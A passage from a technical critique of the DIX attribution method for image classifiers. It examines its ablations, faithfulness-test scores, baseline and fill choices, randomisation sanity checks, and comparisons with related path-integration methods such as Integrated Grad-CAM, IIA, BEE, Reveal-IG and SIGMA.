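None of the ablation runs tests whether the integration is effective, though Barkan and colleagues present the ablation as evidence that it is. A direct test would keep three layers and multiply activations by gradients, but evaluate the gradients only at the actual activations, which would take one gradient evaluation per layer instead of ten. If this version scored as well as DIX3, the integration path would be unnecessary. The closest rival method is LayerCAM, which, as Elisha's thesis describes it, multiplies each activation by its own gradient without a path. It scores only 53.52 on NEG for ResNet101, but it also discards negative gradients, so the gap to DIX3 can't be attributed to the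 path alone.

### Grainy maps and narrow margins

IG's uneven results on CNNs may be due more to the texture of its maps than to their fidelity. Suppose a map gives high scores to a tenth of an object's pixels, scattered evenly over it, and low scores to everything else. POS blacks out the scattered pixels first, which leaves holes all over the object and may soon change the prediction. NEG starts with the low-scoring pixels, so the other nine tenths of the object disappear along with the background, and the prediction fails early. The map could therefore get a poor NEG score even if it were right about the most important pixels.

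Barkan and colleagues recognised this problem and added SIC and AIC to the comparison because researchers had used these tests to evaluate the two IG variants. IG did no better on them. This answers the charge that the team picked tests unfavourable to IG, but smoothing the IG maps and rerunning the tests would be a more direct check.

Vandersmissen and Oramas did this on ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet101, by applying a Gaussian blur to the IG maps.

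| Test | Better | IG | Blurred IG | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.616 |
| Average drop | lower | 96.85% | 44.99% | 14.96% |
| Deletion | lower | 0.059 | 0.134 | 0.169 |
| ROAD | lower | 0.292 | 0.213 | 0.201 |

ROAD is a deletion test that fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. Blurring closed a little under half the gap between IG and Grad-CAM on insertion, nearly two thirds on average drop and most of it on ROAD. It also removed much of IG's advantage on deletion. These figures do not transfer directly to DIX, since Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the true class instead of the predicted one and filled deleted pixels with the dataset's mean colour. But they suggest that a good part of DIX's lead over IG on NEG, INS and ADP comes from smoothness, and that the rest would probably remain after blurring.

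Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that the insertion and deletion tests reward opposite qualities in a map. IG and Grad-CAM fit this description, as each does well on one test and worse on the other, but DIX3 beats both methods on both tests.

The lack of error bars and significance tests matters for the narrower margins. PIC is a percentage of images, so its sampling error can be estimated. At about 37 percent of 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points, or 0.3 for the difference between two independent percentages. DIX3's lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet101 is 0.60 points, about two standard errors. Because both methods explain the same images, the true error is probably smaller. The standard error of the 0.13 lead over IG on POS and DEL cannot be estimated without knowing how much the scores vary between images.

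DIX won all forty tests, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, even though the tests overlap and every network received the same images. Selection bias is harder to rule out. Barkan and colleagues chose to use two or three layers because those versions performed best, and the ablation behind that choice used the same ImageNet images as the comparison with rival methods. The rival methods may not have been tuned on those images.

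### Blacked-out images

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. When the prediction changes, the network may have lost useful information, or it may be reacting to the black areas themselves.

The replacement colour can decide which map is best. Suppose a model's score is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the pixel values are 2 and 5. Blacking out the first pixel lowers the score by 6 and blacking out the second lowers it by 5, so a good map should rank the first pixel higher. Replacing each pixel with a dark grey of value 1.5 lowers the score by 1.5 and 3.5 instead, which reverses the order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, IG is among the methods with the best possible deletion score if the test replaces pixels with zero. If the test adds random noise instead, only the pixel's coefficient matters,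 and a plain gradient map contains these coefficients.

Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using different ways of filling in the removed pixels. The ranking by deletion score changed considerably with the fill. The ranking by insertion score was more stable, but they attribute this to another problem, which is that about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the network's own features. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to that data.

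These findings weaken some of the results for DIX. Its wide lead over IG on NEG and INS comes from tests in which many of the images are unnatural. The images in POS and DEL are probably closer to natural ones, but DIX's lead there on ResNet101 is tiny, and a different fill might reverse it. It is somewhat reassuring that DIX3 also wins on SIC and AIC, which use blur instead of black.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Vandersmissen and Oramas compared three fills (the mean colour, blur and noise) and found that the choice had little effect on how maps ranked, while Picard and colleagues tested more fills and more methods. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, lists fixed-value fills among the known sources of error and points to ROAD as an alternative. Barkan and colleagues did not run ROAD or vary the colour of the removed pixels,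 so it is unclear how much DIX's small leads over the Grad-CAM family depend on the black fill.

### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that some popular methods produce maps that resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no network. They proposed two checks. One replaces the network's learned weights with random values, and the other trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change substantially.

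Barkan and colleagues applied the checks to DIX3 on VGG-19, an older 19-layer CNN. They measured the rank correlation between maps from the original and altered networks, averaged over 50,000 images. The correlation fell markedly as they randomised more layers, starting from the output. It was also low when they randomised any single layer alone, and when they compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels. Elisha's thesis includes examples on two other networks. In one, DIX locates a tabby cat with a trained ResNet50 but not with an untrained one.

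DIX therefore passes the check on weights, which means it does more than trace edges. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM also pass, so passing does not show which of two methods has more fidelity. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this check the bare minimum for an explanation method.

A larger change in the map under the randomisation check does not mean a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of noise get nearly ideal scores when researchers measure the change with a common index of image similarity. In their experiments, a method that did badly on the check beat IG when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that the outcome of the check can depend on the task and the data.

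Barkan and colleagues don't specify whether the rank correlation they used for DIX keeps or ignores the signs of the values. This matters because randomising the top of a network leaves the activations below it unchanged, and DIX multiplies by those activations, so its maps could keep the outline of an object while many signs flip. Adebayo and colleagues observed this with IG. The outline of a bird stayed visible, and the correlation remained substantial when they ignored signs but dropped to about zero when they kept them. However, the pictures in Elisha's thesis show the DIX maps themselves deteriorating as more layers are randomised, so flipped signs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

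Using VGG-19 limits the result further, because that network was not among the five in the main comparison and has no skip connections, the shortcuts that carry activations past a layer in ResNet101 and the transformers. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a 34-layer ResNet and found that its class scores still correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed the random weights. A map with high fidelity should then also stay similar to the original map. A sharp drop in similarity like the one on VGG-19 could therefore count against DIX on ResNet101.

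## DIX among other path-integration methods

*Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) combined a path integral with gradients at an inner layer two years before DIX. Barkan's group then published several methods closely related to DIX, and their scores help show which parts of DIX's design matter.

### Inner-layer integrals before DIX

Sattarzadeh and colleagues wanted to free Grad-CAM from its reliance on the gradient at a single point. Their path runs through the image. The method brightens the photograph from black in 50 equal steps, passes every copy through the network, and takes the activations and gradients at the last convolutional layer:

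$$M^c = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big(\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k(\alpha)}\Big)\big(A^k(\alpha) - A^k(0)\big)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $A^k(\alpha)$ is the activation map of channel $k$ when the image has brightness $\alpha$. This is an average of 50 Grad-CAM maps, apart from a constant factor and the subtraction of the black image's activations.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues list completeness among the improvements, but the formula doesn't satisfy it. Completeness would hold if the formula multiplied each gradient by the distance the activation moves at that step, which gives a quantity researchers have called conductance since 2018. Integrated Grad-CAM instead multiplies each gradient by the total distance covered so far. Suppose a layer has one activation, $A$, which rises evenly from 0 to 2, and the class score is $\min(A, 1)$. The score rises by 1, but the method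 assigns only 0.25, because the gradient is 1 during the first half of the path, where the distance covered averages 0.5, and 0 afterwards.

The gains over Grad-CAM were small. In a test of a ResNet-50 on 4,952 photographs, keeping only the top 15 percent of pixels reduced confidence by an average of 34.49 percent, compared with 35.80 percent for Grad-CAM. Running time rose from 11.3 to 54.8 milliseconds per image, even with 20 steps instead of 50. If the class score is a logit, the small effect is unsurprising, because the logit's gradient at the last layer of a ResNet is constant, so the path only averages in the activation maps of darker copies of the image.

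DIX interpolates the activations and leaves the image unchanged. This saves computation because the lower part of the network runs only once, but a linear mixture of the baseline and actual activations may not correspond to any possible image. Every point on Integrated Grad-CAM's path, by contrast, comes from an unnaturally darkened photograph. The path DIX uses for transformers was not new either, since self-attention attribution, a 2021 method for language models, also scales attention matrices up from zero.

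Barkan and colleagues say that DIX differs from earlier path methods by using inner layers. This is true of the methods they discuss: IG, Blur IG (whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image) and Guided IG (whose path avoids regions with high gradients). But Integrated Grad-CAM also uses inner layers, and it was not among the ten methods they compared with DIX on CNNs. DIX is still distinctive in its extra activation factor, its average over layers, and its common recipe for CNNs and transformers. Because Integrated Grad-CAM and DIX1 both explain the last layer, comparing them would have helped to show whether moving the path into the layer brings any benefit.

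### Nested paths in IIA

Barkan and colleagues presented Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) at the computer vision conference ICCV in October 2023, the same month as DIX. Like DIX, IIA multiplies activations by gradients and uses gradient rollout for transformers, but it nests its integration paths. The two-path version, IIA2, scales the image in ten steps, then takes the last-layer activations from each scaled image and scales those in ten steps. IIA3 adds a path at the second-to-last layer between these two, so ten images lead to 100 sets of last-layer activations and 1,000 gradients.

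For a CNN, the formula for IIA2 reduces to

$$m_{\mathrm{IIA2}}(x) = \int_0^1 m_{\mathrm{DIX1}}\big(x(a)\big)\,da,$$

where $x(a)$ is the copy of the image at strength $a$. IIA2 is thus an average of DIX1 maps, much as Integrated Grad-CAM is an average of Grad-CAM maps, and the difference in score between IIA2 and DIX1 measures what the image path adds.

Neither set of experiments includes the other method. But the team used the same five networks, the same images and the same eight tests, and the scores for the rival methods agree almost everywhere, so the results should be comparable. These are the scores on ResNet101 for the predicted class:

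| Test | Better | DIX1 | IIA2 | DIX3 | IIA3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEG | higher | 55.47 | 56.29 | 57.13 | 56.63 |
| POS | lower | 17.47 | 16.62 | 17.11 | 16.19 |
| INS | higher | 47.53 | 48.01 | 48.91 | 49.12 |
| DEL | lower | 13.72 | 13.18 | 13.36 | 12.74 |
| ADP | lower | 17.21 | 12.79 | 16.02 | 12.84 |
| PIC | higher | 36.54 | 42.96 | 37.29 | 42.91 |
| SIC | higher | 76.85 | 78.52 | 78.12 | 79.92 |
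| AIC | higher | 75.48 | 75.49 | 76.34 | 76.12 |

The image path improves every score, though AIC by only 0.01. The gains are largest on ADP and PIC. Both tests darken much of the photograph, which may favour a map computed by averaging over darkened copies.

IIA3 beats DIX3 on six of the eight tests. Across all five networks, IIA3 scores better in 31 of the 40 cases and DIX3 in eight, with one tie. By its inventors' own measurements, DIX was not their best method even in the month it appeared.

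IIA3 does not average the maps of several layers, so its map of a ResNet101 prediction has only the 7 × 7 cells of the last layer. It still beats DIX3 on POS and DEL, where a finer grid should help. A variant of IIA2 that uses the second-to-last layer, with 14 × 14 cells, shows that a finer grid does help. For the true class, it improves POS from 16.69 to 12.61, but ADP worsens from 12.31 to 38.46 and PIC falls from 45.21 to 21.08. On ViT-Base, where both layers have the same resolution, moving to the earlier one makes all eight scores worse. The benefit on ResNet101 therefore probably comes from the smaller cells, and averaging the two layers, as DIX2 does, looks like a sensible compromise between sharpness and good ADP and PIC scores.

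IIA3 computes 1,000 gradients, compared with 30 for DIX3. On a ResNet, those 1,000 gradients only have to pass through the averaging step and the linear classifier, so they add little computation. Most of the computation is in running ten images through most of the network and 100 sets of activations through its last stage. Barkan and colleagues argue that IIA3 takes about as long as IG or Grad-CAM on a graphics processor that can handle all 1,000 points in one batch. This is a theoretical estimate, and it assumes a lot of memory.

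### Scores that do not match

On ResNet101, IIA2 has a POS score of 16.69 (lower is better). In the ablation study for IIA, integrating over the last layer alone scores 21.76, about five points worse. DIX1 appears to be the same configuration, but it scores 17.47, less than one point worse than IIA2, so adding the image path may help much less than the ablation result implies.

The IIA ablation study explains the true class, while the DIX study explains the predicted class. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because Grad-CAM's score barely changes between the two settings (17.65 and 17.82). *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on random baselines, reports a third figure, a POS score of 17.39 for its last-layer integration. Six of that method's eight scores match those of DIX1 to the second decimal. The 21.76 therefore looks like the outlier, and the image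 path probably adds about one point on POS.

A second oddity is that the IG scores for ViT-Base are identical in the DIX and IIA ablations on all eight tests, even though one table is for the predicted class and the other for the true class. On ResNet101, the same change of class moves IG's NEG score from 45.66 to 42.02. One of the two ViT-Base columns probably belongs to the other setting. DIX3 leads IG by 16 points on NEG for ViT-Base, so a correction similar in size to the ResNet101 change would not reverse the result, but the apparent error is a reason not to read much into small differences between these papers.

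### Random baselines in SIX and BEE

DIX and IIA always start a CNN path from the minimum of each channel. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) made this starting point, or baseline, random in *Stochastic Integrated Explanations for Vision Models*, presented at the data mining conference ICDM that December. Their method, SIX, draws many baselines, computes a map from each and keeps the map that does best on a chosen metric.

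BEE, short for Baseline Exploration-Exploitation, also learns which types of baseline to draw. It chooses among five: a constant value, a blurred copy of the activations, uniform noise, the actual activations plus normally distributed noise, and the activations of other training images. An auxiliary network estimates from the image which type will score well. BEE then draws a baseline of that type, scores the resulting map and updates its estimates. This training uses 5,000 images and is done separately for each metric. For a new image, BEE draws eight baselines, integrates from each over the last layer in ten steps, and returns the map with the best score. An optional version continues the updates on the new image.

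On CNNs, all of these methods except Integrated Grad-CAM integrate the product of activation and gradient, so they differ mainly in path and baseline:

| Method | Path | Baseline | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Grad-CAM | image | black image | 50 |
| DIX3 | last three layers, separately | channel minimum | 30 |
| IIA2 | image and last layer, nested | channel minimum | 100 |
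| IIA3 | image and last two layers, nested | channel minimum | 1,000 |
| BEE | last layer | eight random draws | 80 |

The figure for BEE excludes the computation needed to score the eight candidates. POS, for example, requires running the network on nine partly blacked-out copies of the image for each map. Barkan and colleagues also leave scoring out of their runtime analysis.

BEE scores much better than last-layer integration with a fixed baseline. On ResNet101, BEE without the optional updates raises NEG from 55.41 to 59.10 and PIC from 36.54 to 48.22, and lowers POS from 17.39 to 13.69. These gains are hard to interpret because BEE picks each map with the same test that then evaluates it. Even if random baselines only scattered the scores normally around the old average, the best of eight independent draws would lie about 1.4 standard deviations above that average. This selection effect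 would also produce better scores with more draws, and going from four draws to 64 does raise NEG from 58.39 to 61.57 and lower DEL from 12.12 to 8.47.

The same procedure improves ordinary IG. With learned random baselines, selection and updates on each image, its NEG score rises from 45.66 to 51.26 and its ADP falls from 37.52 to 21.43. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on inner layers. Comparing the best of eight maps with a single random draw, or with the average of the eight, would show how much of the gain comes from better baselines and how much from selecting the best map. Barkan and colleagues plot how the best score so far changes over 100 draws, but their tables start at four draws.

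Selecting a map in this way is legitimate, because the tests need only the network and the image and so can be run on any new photograph. If one of the tests really measured fidelity, choosing the map that scored best on it would be right. But the winning score can't then serve as independent evidence that the map is good. Choosing by NEG and evaluating with SIC would be a better check. BEE's eight scores may also come from eight different maps of the same photograph, whereas DIX's all come from one. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that users usually want a single explanation and leave this to future work.

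The experiments suggest that the DIX baseline is not the best one for these tests. Constant baselines, which include the channel minimum that DIX uses, produced the winning map for only 12 percent of images on NEG and 2 percent on PIC. Baselines that add normal noise to the actual activations won for 46 and 56 percent. This is strange because if the baseline $z$ is the activation $x$ plus noise, $x - z$ is only the noise with its sign reversed. The integral multiplies everything by that difference, so the map should be largely random. Either the code differs from the description, or selection can produce a useful map from noise.

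Two further findings bear directly on DIX. Barkan and colleagues repeated the BEE evaluation with other fills in place of black pixels and report that the trends held. This somewhat eases the concern that the results of such methods depend on the black fill. They also varied the number of steps in last-layer integration on ResNet101:

| Steps | NEG (higher is better) | POS (lower is better) | Time per map |
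|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.86 | 18.16 | 198 ms |
| 10 | 55.41 | 17.39 | 209 ms |
| 50 | 55.49 | 17.31 | 321 ms |
| 100 | 55.52 | 17.28 | 496 ms |

Ten steps are enough at this layer, but the comparison omits the one-step case, evaluated at the actual activations, which would test whether the path is needed.

The group has also carried the approach over to text, with a randomized path-integration method for language models that it published in 2024.

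### Path methods since DIX

Other researchers have kept looking for better paths near the input. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace each image on the path with a cloud of noisy images. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with pure noise, then moves the centre of the cloud towards the photograph while reducing its spread. It integrates the gradient of the average class score over the cloud. Completeness still holds, but for this average rather than the photograph's own score. With ten random samples at each of 50 steps, a map takes about 1.1 seconds on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.165 seconds for IG.

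Murphy and Shrestha measured how much attribution accumulates along each method's path. In IG, Guided IG and Blur IG, most of it accumulates early, while the input is still far from the photograph. This suggests that the extra activation factor in DIX may help at earlier layers partly because it gives less weight to gradients near the baseline, an explanation Barkan and colleagues do not offer. With a baseline of zero, the interpolated activation is $r(t) = t\,x$, so DIX gives the gradient at $t = 0.1$ a tenth of the weight it gives the gradient at $t = 1$. One could test this explanation by weighting plain gradients by $t$, without multiplying by the activation.

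Rankings of path methods may not carry over well between test setups. On ResNet101, with black pixels as the fill, the gap between the INS and DEL scores is 26.4 points for IG, 23.7 for Guided IG and 22.1 for Blur IG. Murphy and Shrestha, who used a ResNet-50 and filled removed pixels from a blurred image, found the reverse order, with a gap of 0.199 for Blur IG, 0.133 for Guided IG and 0.080 for IG. The blurred fill resembles the starting point of Blur IG and could well favour that method, though the setups also differ in other ways, including the choice of logits over probabilities.

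Reveal-IG has its clearest lead on tests that account for the sign of an attribution. One of these, Sensitivity-n, removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the sum of their attributions predicts the change in the logit. On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scores 0.080 and IG scores 0.020, so even the best method predicts the change poorly. The eight tests that Barkan and colleagues chose for DIX do not check signs in this way. DIX could do poorly on Sensitivity-n because it lacks completeness and, on networks with negative activations, can give a positive attribution to a change that lowers the class score.

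*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIGMA, a method that uses no baseline. SIGMA tries random changes to the pixels and repeatedly moves the image in a direction that lowers the network's confidence, until that confidence is below 1 percent. It scales the gradients at each step so that they sum to the drop in confidence, which makes the attribution map complete by construction.

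Henry and colleagues consider it an advantage that SIGMA doesn't need access to inner layers. They argue that choosing a layer requires knowledge of the architecture and may be difficult for vision transformers. They are criticizing IG2, which uses an inner layer to construct its path, but the criticism also applies to DIX. The best reply is that DIX uses the last two or three layers on every network and did well on all five. However, its transformer maps have only one value per patch, while SIGMA can distinguish pixels within a patch. Neither Henry and colleagues nor Murphy and Shrestha included DIX or IIA in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether the newer paths are better than a path through the inner layers.
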